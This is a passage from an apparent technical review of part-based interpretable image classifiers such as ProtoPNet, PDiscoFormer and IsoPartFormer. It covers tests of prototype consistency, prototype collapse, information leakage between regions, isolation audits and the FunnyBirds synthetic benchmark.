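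*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ProtoViT, which builds each prototype from several small pieces. The pieces can shift relative to one another to fit irregularly shaped objects, and their number varies between prototypes. Ma and colleagues call the pieces "parts", although a piece need not correspond to a part of the animal.

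*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu et al., 2025) takes features from a large pretrained vision model, groups similar ones within each class, and uses the groups as prototypes. It does not adjust the prototypes by gradient descent.

### Dividing the object into regions

ProtoPNet's ten boxes may overlap, or leave most of the bird uncovered. Part discovery divides up the whole picture instead. In *PDiscoNet*, van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) give the network K learned vectors for regions and one for the background. At each position of the feature grid, region k receives a share of attention:

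a_k = exp(−d_k²) / Σ_l exp(−d_l²)

Here d_k is the distance from the feature at that position to the vector for region k, and the sum runs over all K + 1 vectors. The shares at one position add up to 1. For example, squared distances of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 give shares of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. The shares for one region across the grid form that region's attention map.

For each region, the model averages the features, weighted by the map, and computes class scores from that average. The final score for a class is the mean of its scores over the K regions, excluding the background. All the bird species share the same regions, and van der Klis and colleagues used only 4, 8 or 16 of them, so a user has far fewer things to inspect than with ProtoPNet, which has 2,000 prototypes.

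Class labels alone would not make these maps resemble parts. PDiscoNet therefore adds four losses to the classification error:

- Presence: every region must appear somewhere in each batch of training pictures.
- Distinctness: the averaged features of different regions should be dissimilar.
- Equivariance: if someone shifts, rotates or rescales the picture, the maps should change in the same way.
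- Compactness: each map should be concentrated around one centre.

Training also leaves out whole regions at random, so the classifier cannot rely on a single region, such as a bird's head.

The compactness loss suits a beak better than a snake, an open wing or a plant with several flowers. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a smoothness loss called total variation, which adds up the changes in a map between neighbouring positions. Scattered specks and ragged borders raise this sum much more than a large or oddly shaped region with a clean border does. Another loss pushes each position to belong to only one region, and the background must appear in every picture, preferably near the edges. The features come from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled pictures, which *PDiscoFormer* leaves nearly all unchanged.

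Normalised mutual information measures how well the regions agree with CUB's part labels, and is 100 when the two correspond exactly. With 16 regions, PDiscoFormer scored 73.4 and PDiscoNet 56.9. Grouping the features of another transformer trained without labels, with no classification training, gave 50.6. Much of the division into parts therefore seems to exist before the model learns to tell species apart.

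A model can classify well even when its regions match the object's parts poorly. On PartImageNet with 25 regions, removing the smoothness loss cut the adjusted Rand index, another measure of agreement with the labelled parts, from 59.3 to 25.4, while accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%. On birds, however, the same change lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. Aniraj and colleagues ran PDiscoNet on their transformer with four regions on a dataset of flowers. It classified 95.5% of the flowers correctly, although its regions together had an overlap score of only 2% with the flowers' outlines. Perhaps the features beside a flower also carried information about it, or perhaps faint attention on the flower was enough. Either way, the maps would have given a user a poor idea of why the model succeeded. Van der Klis and colleagues acknowledge that information from the background or neighbouring parts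 can leak into a region's features.

### Where the names come from

The number of regions, K, largely determines what counts as a part. With 4 regions on birds, PDiscoFormer put the beak and legs in the same region. With 16, it separated several areas of the wing. No everyday word covers both a beak and legs, but the classifier can use such a region as easily as any other.

People name the parts after training, by looking at the maps. Van der Klis and colleagues write that by checking a few pictures, "we can easily assign semantic meaning to each part". On PartImageNet, they noticed one region that covered the heads of mammals and birds and another that covered the heads of reptiles and amphibians. Both regions could be called "head", so a user who read only the name wouldn't know that the model separates these two groups.

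In pictures of four-legged animals, Aniraj and colleagues identify one PDiscoFormer region as the snout and another as the ears. On a cat, the snout region would include the roots of the whiskers. The map fits the names "whiskers" and "nose" equally well, so a reader's choice between them reflects their beliefs about cats, such as whether they expect whiskers to matter.

ProtoPNet leaves the same gap. Even if everyone agrees that two boxes show heads, the model could have matched them by colour, texture or shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a method that estimates how much each of these properties matters to a prototype.

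### Whether a prototype stays on one part

A name is useful only if it also fits the next picture. Huang and colleagues test this with the part locations in CUB. For each prototype, they take all test pictures of its species, find the point where the enlarged similarity map peaks, and draw a box of 72 × 72 pixels around it. They then note which of the 15 labelled parts lie inside. If a_i is the fraction of pictures in which part i is in the box, then:

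consistency = share of prototypes for which the largest a_i is at least 0.8

The stability score is how often the parts in the box stay exactly the same when random noise is added to the pictures, averaged over all prototypes.

Across five convolutional networks, 15.1% to 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent. Most therefore did not match the same part from image to image, so a name chosen from one image would often be wrong for others. Stability was 53.8% to 60.4%. Huang and colleagues raised consistency to 56.5% to 72.0% in a revised model, partly by making each class score depend only on that class's prototypes, with positive weights.

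The test allows a fairly wide margin for location. The box covers a tenth of a 224-pixel picture, and a bird's beak, forehead, crown and eyes lie close together, so a consistent prototype might respond to any of them. The test is harder to pass for parts that are often hidden. Under the published formula, a part that is out of view in more than a fifth of the pictures cannot reach 0.8, so a prototype that found a cat's claws every time they were visible would probably still fail.

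More importantly for a part explanation, both scores depend only on where the similarity peaks, not on the weights that turn similarities into class scores. In the cat-or-dog case above, setting the first cat prototype's weight to 0 would lower the cat logit from 6.40 to 1.79 and change the answer to "dog". The prototype's consistency would stay the same, because its map would still peak in the same places. A high score shows that a prototype lands on the same body part from picture to picture, but not that the decision used the prototype or that the feature at that location depends only on the part beneath it.

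Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that consistency is linked to the decision. For a given network, the more accurate prototype models were generally also more consistent, and ProtoPNet did better on species with more consistent prototypes. They argue that a model which compares one bird's head with another bird's stomach will make mistakes. That is plausible, but better features could also raise accuracy and consistency separately. ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, is an exception in their results. Five ProtoTrees together reached 87.2% accuracy with a consistency of 16.8%, while one copy of the revised model reached 87.1% accuracy with a consistency of 56.9%.

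*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) derives prototypes from ordinary classifiers after training. On four networks, these prototypes scored 3.8 to 9.4 points higher on consistency than those of earlier prototype models. A high consistency score is therefore not evidence that a network learned by comparing patches with prototypes.

### Prototypes that collapse together

A prototype can be consistent and still add nothing to the explanation if another prototype already covers the same region. Researchers call this prototype collapse. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) show a bird species for which 6 of ProtoPNet's 10 prototypes matched nearly identical wing patterns. For the American goldfinch, 5 of the 10 matched the background. A user might read six wing boxes as six separate reasons, although covering the wing would probably weaken all six matches.

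Lin and Wright chose these two birds as illustrations, so the counts are weak evidence about the average species. For all of CUB, they report two scores from 0 to 1. Coverage is high when most prototypes fall on labelled parts and most labelled parts have a prototype. Diversity is 1 minus the average of two penalties, one for overlap between prototypes on the same part and one for uneven distribution of prototypes over parts.

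| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare, which shares prototypes between classes | 74.4% | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet, which ties prototypes to specific pixels | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| Lin and Wright's model | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

ProtoPNet's diversity of 0.152 means the two faults averaged 0.848 out of a possible 1, so the problem extends beyond the illustrated birds. PixPNet's prototypes were the most varied, but they matched the labelled parts worst.

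In Lin and Wright's model, each class has ten prototypes, and each prototype gets its features from a different self-attention unit. The model also penalises matches on the background. A very strict limit on these matches reduced accuracy, and allowing a moderate amount gave the best results. Lin and Wright suggest that the edge of an object and its immediate surroundings contain useful evidence.

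Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that prototypes collapse because of the classification loss itself. Late in training, this loss tends to pull all the features of a class towards their average, which is called neural collapse. Prototypes that follow the features then move towards the same point. If neural collapse were complete, the features at every position would be identical and a heat map could not locate anything, so real networks must stop well short of it. Jia and colleagues do not count collapsed prototypes.

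To remedy this, they force the prototypes of a class to be orthogonal, so that none points even partly in the direction of another. Without this constraint, accuracy on CUB fell from 88.4% to 85.2% and consistency from 76.8% to 65.0%. They report a consistency of 56.0% for ProtoPNet, far above the figures from Huang and colleagues, so consistency scores from different papers are not comparable. Orthogonal prototypes can still match the same place in a picture, so two further losses discourage that. The model can also switch off unneeded prototypes, and most bird pictures activated only three.

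Carretero and colleagues fix the prototypes before training, as separate axes of the feature space, and train the network to produce features that fit them. At each position the prototypes' responses sum to 1, much as they do across PDiscoNet's regions, so no two prototypes can both respond strongly to the same spot.

Spreading prototypes over the body does not necessarily make an explanation more faithful. If a species differs from its relatives mainly in its wing pattern, six wing prototypes may be a repetitive but accurate description of what the model uses. Ten prototypes on ten body parts look more like a field guide entry, and people may well find them more convincing. The prototypes in all three of these 2026 models feed directly into the class scores, so separating them changes the classifier as well as its explanation. But Coverage and Diversity, like consistency, measure only where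 the prototypes land. A model could score well on both while nearly all of the margin still came from the wing.

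## Tests that remove, isolate or replace parts in photographs

When ProtoPNet draws a box on a bird's wing, its training doesn't ensure that the wing resembles the prototype's training patch in a way people would recognise, or that the similarity score came from the pixels inside the box. A reader who sees the box will probably assume both. Researchers began testing these assumptions in 2021, at first by altering photographs slightly and later by removing everything except a single part.

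### Early tests of ProtoPNet's boxes

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested the first assumption. They trained three ProtoPNets on CUB and looked for prototypes that matched a sensible place in a test picture, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then computed noise that lowered the similarity there and raised it at another place they chose. The noise changed no pixel by more than 8 brightness steps, too few for people to notice. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The networks still named the right species for all the altered pictures, so a user would have seen a correct answer with a nonsensical explanation.

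Noise like this has to be constructed on purpose, so the result means little for ordinary photographs. The second experiment is more worrying because it used JPEG compression, which is very common. Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their pictures before training, as might happen if pictures of different species came from different sources. The prototypes matched sensible places with high similarity when the test pictures were compressed, but the similarities dropped sharply and accuracy fell with the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression as evidence for those species, which a person could not tell from a box drawn on a wing.

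The published evidence is mostly examples, and Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution about prototypes but do not call for abandoning them. They also report that training on altered pictures makes ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

Both experiments changed pixels under the box. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, left those pixels alone and changed only the rest of the picture. For each CUB test picture, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map. They then searched for changes outside the box that would lower the similarity as much as possible, and measured the relative drop:

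activation change = (similarity before − similarity after) / similarity before

If the score depended only on pixels in the box, this would always be 0. In one of their examples it was 0.75. They also recorded how far the box moved, how many prototypes of other species overtook the original one, and how much accuracy fell. Of the four prototype models they tested, ProtoPNet did worst on everything except the movement of the box. TesNet, which uses a different measure of similarity, did best. Two of the models did better when built on VGG16, a network with narrower receptive fields, which suggests that wide receptive fields are part of the cause.

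These are worst-case numbers. A search for the most damaging change shows that pixels outside the box can control the score, but not how much they affect it in an ordinary photograph. As a partial remedy, Sacha and colleagues have the network process each picture a second time during training, with everything outside the highlighted region hidden, and add a penalty that grows with the difference between the two similarity maps. This made all four models more robust on the benchmark, but training took about 40% longer.

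### Why an enlarged map can mark the wrong pixels

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, blame the way ProtoPNet draws its boxes, which treats each cell of the similarity grid as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it. In most of the networks that earlier prototype models used, a cell's receptive field covers on average 100% of the picture, and even in VGG19, where it is smallest, it covers about 70%. The box therefore leaves out most of the pixels that could have affected the score.

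Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove in *Keep the Faith* that nothing guarantees the box is roughly in the right place, even if pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually matter most. Their counterexample is a network of two layers, each with a 3 × 3 window whose weights are all 0 except for a 1 in the top left corner. Each layer copies values down and to the right. Given a 3 × 3 picture with only the top left pixel lit, the network outputs a 2 × 2 grid with only the bottom right cell active. Enlarging that grid highlights the bottom right of the picture, although the only pixel that mattered was in the opposite corner.

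Nobody would train such a network to recognise birds, and one counterexample cannot show how often real maps are wrong. To measure this, both groups tested the maps by adding or removing pixels.

Carmichael and colleagues compared ProtoPNet's enlarged map with a corrected one, which assigns each similarity to the whole receptive field it came from and keeps the largest value where fields overlap. They started from an image of random noise and restored the real pixels one by one in the order the map ranked them, highest first, until the prototype's similarity had recovered. In a shortened VGG16 with an average receptive field of 15.7% of the picture, this took 7.0% of the pixels with the corrected map and 35.5% with the enlarged one. In a shortened VGG19, it took 21.4% with the corrected map and 99.9% with the enlarged one, which had ranked some of the pixels that the score needed almost last.

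Carmichael and colleagues' own model, PixPNet, uses shortened networks so that each prototype can depend only on a limited region. On uncropped CUB pictures, it reached 75.3% accuracy with an average receptive field of 9.7% of the picture and 79.8% with one of 52.5%. The most accurate version reached 81.8%, but its receptive fields cover the whole picture, so it lacks the limit on regions that was supposed to set PixPNet apart. The versions use different networks, so receptive field is not the only difference between them. Carmichael and colleagues also found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors used accuracy on the test pictures to guide training, which may have inflated the accuracies reported for those models.

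Wolf and colleagues replaced the enlarged map with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are pixels and the result is the distance between the picture's features and a prototype. If f(S) is that distance when only the pixels in the set S are visible, then:

credit of pixel i = average of [f(S with i added) − f(S)]

The average is taken over every order in which the pixels could appear, and S contains the pixels that come before i. The credits then add up to the total change in distance, and a pixel with no effect gets a credit of 0. ProtoPNet's maps have neither property. The exact average can't be computed for a photograph, so Wolf and colleagues approximated it.

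They tested both kinds of map on the training pictures that the prototypes came from, where the distance starts at 0. They removed the highest-ranked pixels first and scored how much the distance grew. On CUB, the score was 0.0004 in absolute value for ProtoPNet's maps and 3.7 for the Shapley maps. On chest X-rays, the scores were 0.0014 and 8.8. The test favours Shapley values because they are defined by the effect of hiding pixels, but that can hardly explain a difference of several thousand times.

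The Shapley maps are also much harder to read. Most bird prototypes depended on both the head and the body, and on large areas of background. A user who had named one of these prototypes "head" after seeing ProtoPNet's box would have described only part of what it depended on.

### Location in concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model draws no box, but an attribute such as "black bill" still implies a location. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define an attribute's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine it. A model respects locality if changes outside that region leave its prediction of the attribute alone. They measure this in three ways:

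- Adversarial change: find the alteration outside the region that changes the prediction most.
- Real pictures: among pictures with the same correct value for the attribute, find the one whose prediction differs most.
- Masking: cover the attribute's own region, then cover the region of an unrelated attribute, and compare the effects.

Suppose a model predicts "black bill" with a value of 0.9. If covering the bill lowers this to 0.3 and covering the legs lowers it to 0.5, the relevant change is 0.6 and the irrelevant change is 0.4. With perfect locality, the irrelevant change would be 0. Raman and colleagues found that many concept bottlenecks in practical use fail such tests, even on datasets where the training pictures contain no shortcut that would make the wrong part of the image useful for the prediction.

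The first test may produce pictures unlike any photograph. The second uses only real pictures, but the bills of two black-billed birds still differ in other ways, so a difference between the model's predictions for them may come from the bills rather than the rest of the picture. Masking avoids this problem, but it can also produce unnatural pictures, though to a lesser degree than the first test.

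Raman and colleagues also consider the objection that using evidence from elsewhere is a strength, because it makes attribute predictions more accurate. A model that infers a hidden bill's colour from the plumage may well be right. But when "black bill" then appears as the reason for a species, the explanation attributes to the bill what the model inferred from the plumage.

### Measuring what a part's features contain

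Correlations like the one between bill and plumage make leakage hard to measure. If features taken from the wing predict the bill's colour, they may contain information from the bill's pixels, or the wing alone, cut out of the photograph, may be enough to guess the colour. Aniraj and colleagues designed their 2026 study of leakage to separate these two possibilities.

They used PDiscoFormer to divide each object into regions and matched the regions to named parts. A pretrained transformer, which they left unchanged, supplied the features. For each region they trained a separate linear layer to predict the attributes of every part from that region's features alone. The specificity of part g is:

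PS_g = (average score on g's attributes from regions on g) − (average score on g's attributes from all other regions)

The scores are mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1. Part specificity (PS) is the average of PS_g over all parts. If features from the head score 0.40 on head attributes and features from other regions score 0.38, the specificity of the head is 0.02, which means that features from other regions predict head attributes almost as well as features from the head do.

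Aniraj and colleagues calculated PS twice for each transformer, once with late masking and once with early masking. In late masking, which most part-based models use, the transformer processes the whole picture before the mask selects the tokens that lie on the part. Early masking isolates the part by applying the mask inside every layer, so the tokens on a part exchange information only with one another and with their own copy of the extra tokens that collect information.

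Early masking therefore serves as the control. It preserves real correlations between parts, so an isolated wing still allows a good guess about a bill of matching colour. If these correlations alone explained a low PS, early masking would give the same low value. A higher PS under early masking suggests leakage.

| Transformer | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
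| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

The birds are from CUB and the faces from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with attributes such as "wearing hat" and "smiling". For DINOv3 on faces, PS was 0.036 with late masking and 0.266 with early masking, about seven times as high. With late masking, features from other regions predicted an attribute almost as well as features from the correct region. They lost most of that ability when early masking stopped the regions from exchanging information.

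The increase on birds is smaller and varies more between models. Aniraj and colleagues describe it as about threefold, but across the seven transformers for which they give both values, it ranges from 1.2 times for MAE to 3.7 times for DINOv3. They suggest that the colours of a bird's head and wing go together more reliably than a hat and a smile do, which would keep PS low even without leakage. If so, CUB, the dataset usually used to test part explanations, may be poorly suited to detecting leakage.

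The transformers had never processed isolated parts before, but that probably doesn't explain why the difference between the features of the right region and those of the wrong ones grew. Unfamiliar input should harm both, which would tend to shrink the difference.

Aniraj and colleagues used a different measure for chest X-rays, because a finding such as fluid or a collapsed lung can appear in different places. For each finding, they took the region that predicted it most strongly and checked whether it overlapped the area that radiologists had outlined. With RAD-DINO, a transformer trained on chest X-rays, the two overlapped in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking, averaged over ten findings. The test is lenient, because any overlap counted as success. The results for single findings are also uncertain. RAD-DINO's largest gain, from 40% to 90%, was for collapsed lungs,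 but every transformer's result for that finding is a multiple of 10%, which suggests very few pictures. For lung lesions, RAD-DINO did worse with early masking.

### Masking in two stages

Early masking can also be built into a model. In Aniraj and colleagues' two-stage model, one transformer finds the regions and a second processes each region separately to predict attributes. Overlap with the radiologists' outlines was 28% with soft masks, which let faint signals through from other regions, and 56% with strict yes-or-no masks, compared with 58% for a one-stage model. The best version reached 76%. It used strict masks for its predictions, but training adjusted the regions as if the masks were soft, so a region could grow when its neighbouring pixels were useful.

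With strict masks, a region has to cover everything the prediction depends on. A model with leakage can mark a small region on one lung and still receive information from the other. Several versions marked only the left lung, while the best version marked both.

The second stage alone predicted attributes less accurately than the one-stage model, scoring 63.5 instead of 72.0 on faces, 81.0 instead of 87.6 on X-rays, and 34.2 instead of 34.7 on birds. Adding the two stages' scores gave 73.9, 88.4 and 36.3, all better than the one-stage model. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that users need not choose between accuracy and interpretability. That seems too optimistic, because the first stage still leaks information from outside the isolated regions, and the combined answer depends on it. A hospital that used the combination would have an explanation for only one of the two stages. The two-stage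 model is also less than half as fast, processing 143 pictures per second instead of 310.

Part specificity measures what information the features contain. A classifier built on those features might still ignore all the leaked information, even if that is unlikely. Testing this requires removing the leaked information and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

### The isolation audit

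Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested six published classifiers that explain their answers by regions. They passed the tokens of one region from each explanation at a time through the transformer, with all other patches deleted from the input. They measured accuracy with the classifier's weights unchanged, then retrained its last layers with the regions still isolated and measured accuracy again.

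They also measured leakage by editing the pictures. Let e_n(x) be the evidence that a classifier credits to region n in picture x. Let x_n be the same picture with everything except region n removed, and x_−n the picture with only region n removed. Then:

cross-part conflation = Σ_n |e_n(x_n) − e_n(x)| / Σ_n |e_n(x)|

retained evidence = Σ_n |e_n(x_−n)| / Σ_n |e_n(x)|

For example, system B, the invented cat classifier that computes its whisker score from features of the whole face, gives a whisker score of 1.2 on the full photograph and 1.1 with the whiskers covered. The whiskers' retained evidence is therefore 1.1 / 1.2, or 92%. If covering everything except the whiskers lowers the score to 0.2, the conflation is |0.2 − 1.2| / 1.2, or 83%. Both values are 0 for system A, which computes each score from the part's own pixels. The formulas add up these differences over all the regions in an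 explanation.

A third test checks whether an explanation predicts how much the classification changes when a region is removed. Tomczyk and colleagues removed each region in turn and compared the change with the contribution the explanation had assigned to that region. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means that both put the regions in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

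The table gives their results on CUB. The last three columns come from 200 test pictures, and in the conflation and retained columns the average colour replaces the removed pixels. ProtoPFormer is a transformer version of ProtoPNet, though ProtoPNet also runs on a transformer here. SOP ("sum of parts") encodes groups of features separately and adds up their scores. IsoPartFormer is Tomczyk and colleagues' own classifier. Its first accuracy is for a version with full attention between parts, and its accuracy under "Retrained" is for the isolated version.

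| Model | Accuracy, original | Isolated | Retrained | Conflation | Retained | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% | 0.34 |
| Zhu's part prototypes | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% | 0.23 |
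| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% | – | 91.9% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.94 |

Isolating the parts lowered the performance of the five prototype and part-discovery models by 33 to 82 percentage points. When the models' regions were covered, 66% to 86% of the evidence attributed to those regions remained. System B, at 92%, is therefore only slightly worse than real classifiers. The claimed contributions also correlated weakly with the effect of removing a region, at most 0.34.

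### A classifier made of isolated parts

IsoPartFormer divides the object into six regions, without using any part labels, and isolates each one. Some evidence lies in how two parts go together, so the model also processes every pair of regions, which gives up to 15 pairs. The logit for class c is:

z_c = Σ_k s × w_k × (cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1) + Σ_uv (s′ / E) × (cos(f_uv, Q_c,uv) − 1)

f_k holds the features of part k, P_ck is the prototype of that part for class c, and w_k is the share of the object's area that the part covers. In the second sum, f_uv and Q_c,uv are the features and prototype for the pair of parts u and v, and E is the number of pairs. The scales s and s′ are learned. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 for a perfect match, which adds 0 to the logit, and any weaker match lowers the logit.

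Every term is 0 or negative, so a term can be interpreted only by comparison with other classes. The explanation calculates each part's contribution by subtracting its average term for the three next-highest-scoring classes from its term for the predicted class. If the head's term is −0.5 for the predicted species and −0.9, −1.1 and −1.3 for the next three, the head's contribution is −0.5 + 1.1 = 0.6. The contributions of all parts and pairs add up exactly to the predicted class's lead over the average score of those three classes.

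In a swap test, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of an animal or vehicle with the same part from a picture of another class. On the datasets of closely related classes, the swapped part's own term favoured the original class in at most 0.5% of cases and the class of the donor picture in 57% to 80%. The terms of the other parts changed by at most 0.044. A user of the model could therefore work out the effect of giving a bird another bird's head from the head's own term and the pairs that include the head.

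Isolating parts reduces IsoPartFormer's accuracy fairly little. It scored 0.7 to 3.2 points lower on birds, aircraft and cars than the same model with full attention. Over eleven datasets, the isolated model averaged 94.3%, compared with 93.7% for the best of the original, leaky models, but it used a much larger transformer. With a transformer the same size as its rival's, it averaged 93.0%. It is fair to say that isolation loses almost no accuracy, but the claim that it loses none depends partly on the transformer's size.

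### How much the audit proves

Accuracy may fall under isolation because the classifier has lost leaked information that it relied on, or because it was never trained on lone fragments of a bird. Only the first cause bears on whether its explanations were faithful. Retraining is meant to remove the second cause, but only the last layers are retrained, so the earlier ones still process fragments as they learned to process whole pictures.

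Retraining also changes the model being tested. PDiscoFormer lost 32.9 points under isolation on CUB and regained 29.2 of them after retraining. On pictures of aircraft, it scored 50.6% in its original form and 84.7% after isolation and retraining, so the retraining must have fixed something unrelated to leakage. These results show that PDiscoFormer can do without most of the leaked information once retrained, but not that the original model, which produced the explanations, did without it.

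ProtoViT's fall to 0.7% is the most dramatic figure and probably the least informative. Its prototypes consist of a few small pieces, so a transformer that receives only those gets very little of the image. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave ProtoViT their own, larger regions, it reached 44.8%. They cite this as evidence that the collapse was not an artefact of their method, but it also means that more than half of the drop depended on the size of the regions. The remaining gap of about 38 points is still large and similar to the losses of the other prototype models.

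The pixel measures also need careful interpretation. Covering a region left 82.5% of its evidence in ProtoViT, which suggests that the evidence came from elsewhere. But covering everything else changed the evidence by only 9.8%, which suggests that it came from the region. Perhaps the region and its surroundings contain the same information. Or perhaps most of the score hardly depends on the picture, as with ProtoPNet's similarities, which never reach 0. In that case, small differences between classes could decide the answer even if the total barely changed. Retained evidence can also come from the replacement pixels. IsoPartFormer, in which information cannot leak between parts, still kept 18.8% of the evidence when the experimenters blurred a part instead of painting it over, presumably because a blurred wing is still recognisable as a wing.

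SOP shows that low leakage is not sufficient. It had little conflation and little retained evidence, and retraining made it more accurate, but its rank correlation was 0.04, the lowest of all. SOP chooses new groups of features for every picture, so covering one group may change the others, and its claimed contributions then fail to predict the result.

IsoPartFormer was bound to do well in this audit. Its regions are large and cover the whole object together, and training required each region to identify the class on its own. Its conflation of 0 follows from the design and would be the same before any training. The rank correlation of 0.94 is more impressive, because covering a part leaves a patch of plain colour that still gets a score. However, a model that adds up separate terms has an obvious advantage on such a test.

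A comparison inside IsoPartFormer avoids most of these problems, because only the isolation changes while the regions and the underlying transformer stay the same. With the transformer's weights frozen, isolating the parts raised the rank correlation from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Tomczyk and colleagues then trained the last layers with and without isolation. With full attention, accuracy rose to 92.6%, but conflation rose from 8.2% to 20.4% and the rank correlation fell to 0.31. With isolation, accuracy reached 91.9% and the correlation 0.90. This is the study's best evidence that attention between parts makes explanations less faithful. It also suggests that ordinary training for accuracy makes the problem worse, since it rewards a part's features for including useful information from anywhere in the picture.

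Even IsoPartFormer does not isolate parts completely. It chooses regions using features from a transformer that has processed the whole object, so the outline of the "head" may depend on the rest of the bird, and the encoder receives that outline along with the pixels. The weight w_k is the part's share of the whole object, so it changes with the size of the other parts. The pair terms mix two parts by design. The explanation credits these terms to the pair, but does not show how much of a head-and-wing term came from the wing.

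A stricter design could close those gaps, but it still would not justify the word "whiskers". The whiskers would share a region with the muzzle or the whole head, and isolating that region would not show how the model used its pixels. If the cat pictures in the training set had been compressed and the dog pictures had not, as with the bird pictures of Hoffmann and colleagues, a classifier could recognise cats by the traces of compression on their faces. Those traces would all lie inside the head region, so the model would have a conflation of 0. Covering the head would also lower the score, as expected from the explanation.

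## Tests on generated images whose parts are known

Painting over a cat's head in a photograph removes the head, but it also adds a patch of plain colour unlike anything in the classifier's training pictures. If the score for "cat" falls, either change could be the cause. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) blanked out the square whose loss did the most damage, and a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 41.9%. They then trained the network further on photographs, half of which had a random square missing. Its accuracy was then 76.9% on whole pictures and 54.0% after the most damaging deletion. About a third of the original drop in accuracy therefore seems to have come from the blank square being unfamiliar, though the extra training may also have taught the network to make better use of what remained.

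Cutting the mask to the outline of the part doesn't solve this, because a wing-shaped hole still shows the shape of the wing. Photographs also lack a proper comparison, since nearly every photograph of a cat's whiskers also shows its muzzle, and nobody has a second photograph of the same cat in the same pose without whiskers. The isolation audit used replacement colours and retraining to work around these problems. With generated pictures, an experimenter can produce the same scene again with one part missing or exchanged.

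### Birds assembled from parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced 50 species of cartoon bird for this purpose. A 3D program attaches a beak (4 kinds), eyes (3), feet (4), a tail (9) and wings (6) to the same neutral body, which allows 2,592 combinations. The 50 species were drawn at random from these. The program also varies the lighting and the camera angle and scatters objects in the background. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, and a human expert named the right species for 97.4% of the test pictures. When all five parts were removed, the species could not be identified better than by random guessing, so the background does not reveal it.

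Hesse and colleagues removed up to five random parts from the birds in half of the training pictures, so that a bird without a beak, for example, would be an ordinary input for the networks. If the remaining parts fit several species, the correct answer assigns equal probability to each of them.

The true importance of a part comes from rendering the scene again without it:

importance of part p = logit(whole bird) − logit(bird without p)

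If the logit for the bird's own species is 9.0 with the whole bird and 6.5 without the tail, the tail's importance is the difference, 2.5. This measurement doesn't depend on an explanation, so Hesse and colleagues can use it to check any explanation that assigns scores to parts.

### From explanations to part scores

Explanations come in different forms, so Hesse and colleagues convert each one into a number for every part and a list of the parts that count as important. For a heat map, a part's number is the sum of the map's values inside the part's outline, which the 3D program supplies exactly. They list the part if its number exceeds t% of the map's total. For ProtoPNet, they fill each prototype's box with its similarity multiplied by its class weight, then add up the values that fall on each part. They choose the t that best balances listing too few parts against listing too many. They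 warn that there may be no single correct conversion, so comparisons between different forms of explanation need caution.

Six measures then test the numbers and the lists:

| Measure | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | Lists a set of parts that is enough to identify the species |
| Preservation check | Lists parts that keep the prediction the same when all other parts are gone |
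| Deletion check | Lists parts whose joint removal changes the prediction |
| Distractibility | Leaves out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5% |
| Single deletion | Ranks the parts in the order of their true importance |
| Target sensitivity | Credits different parts when the question is about a different species |

The first four measures make up a completeness score, in which distractibility counts for half. Single deletion alone gives the correctness score:

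SD = ½ + ½ × (average rank correlation between part scores and true importances)

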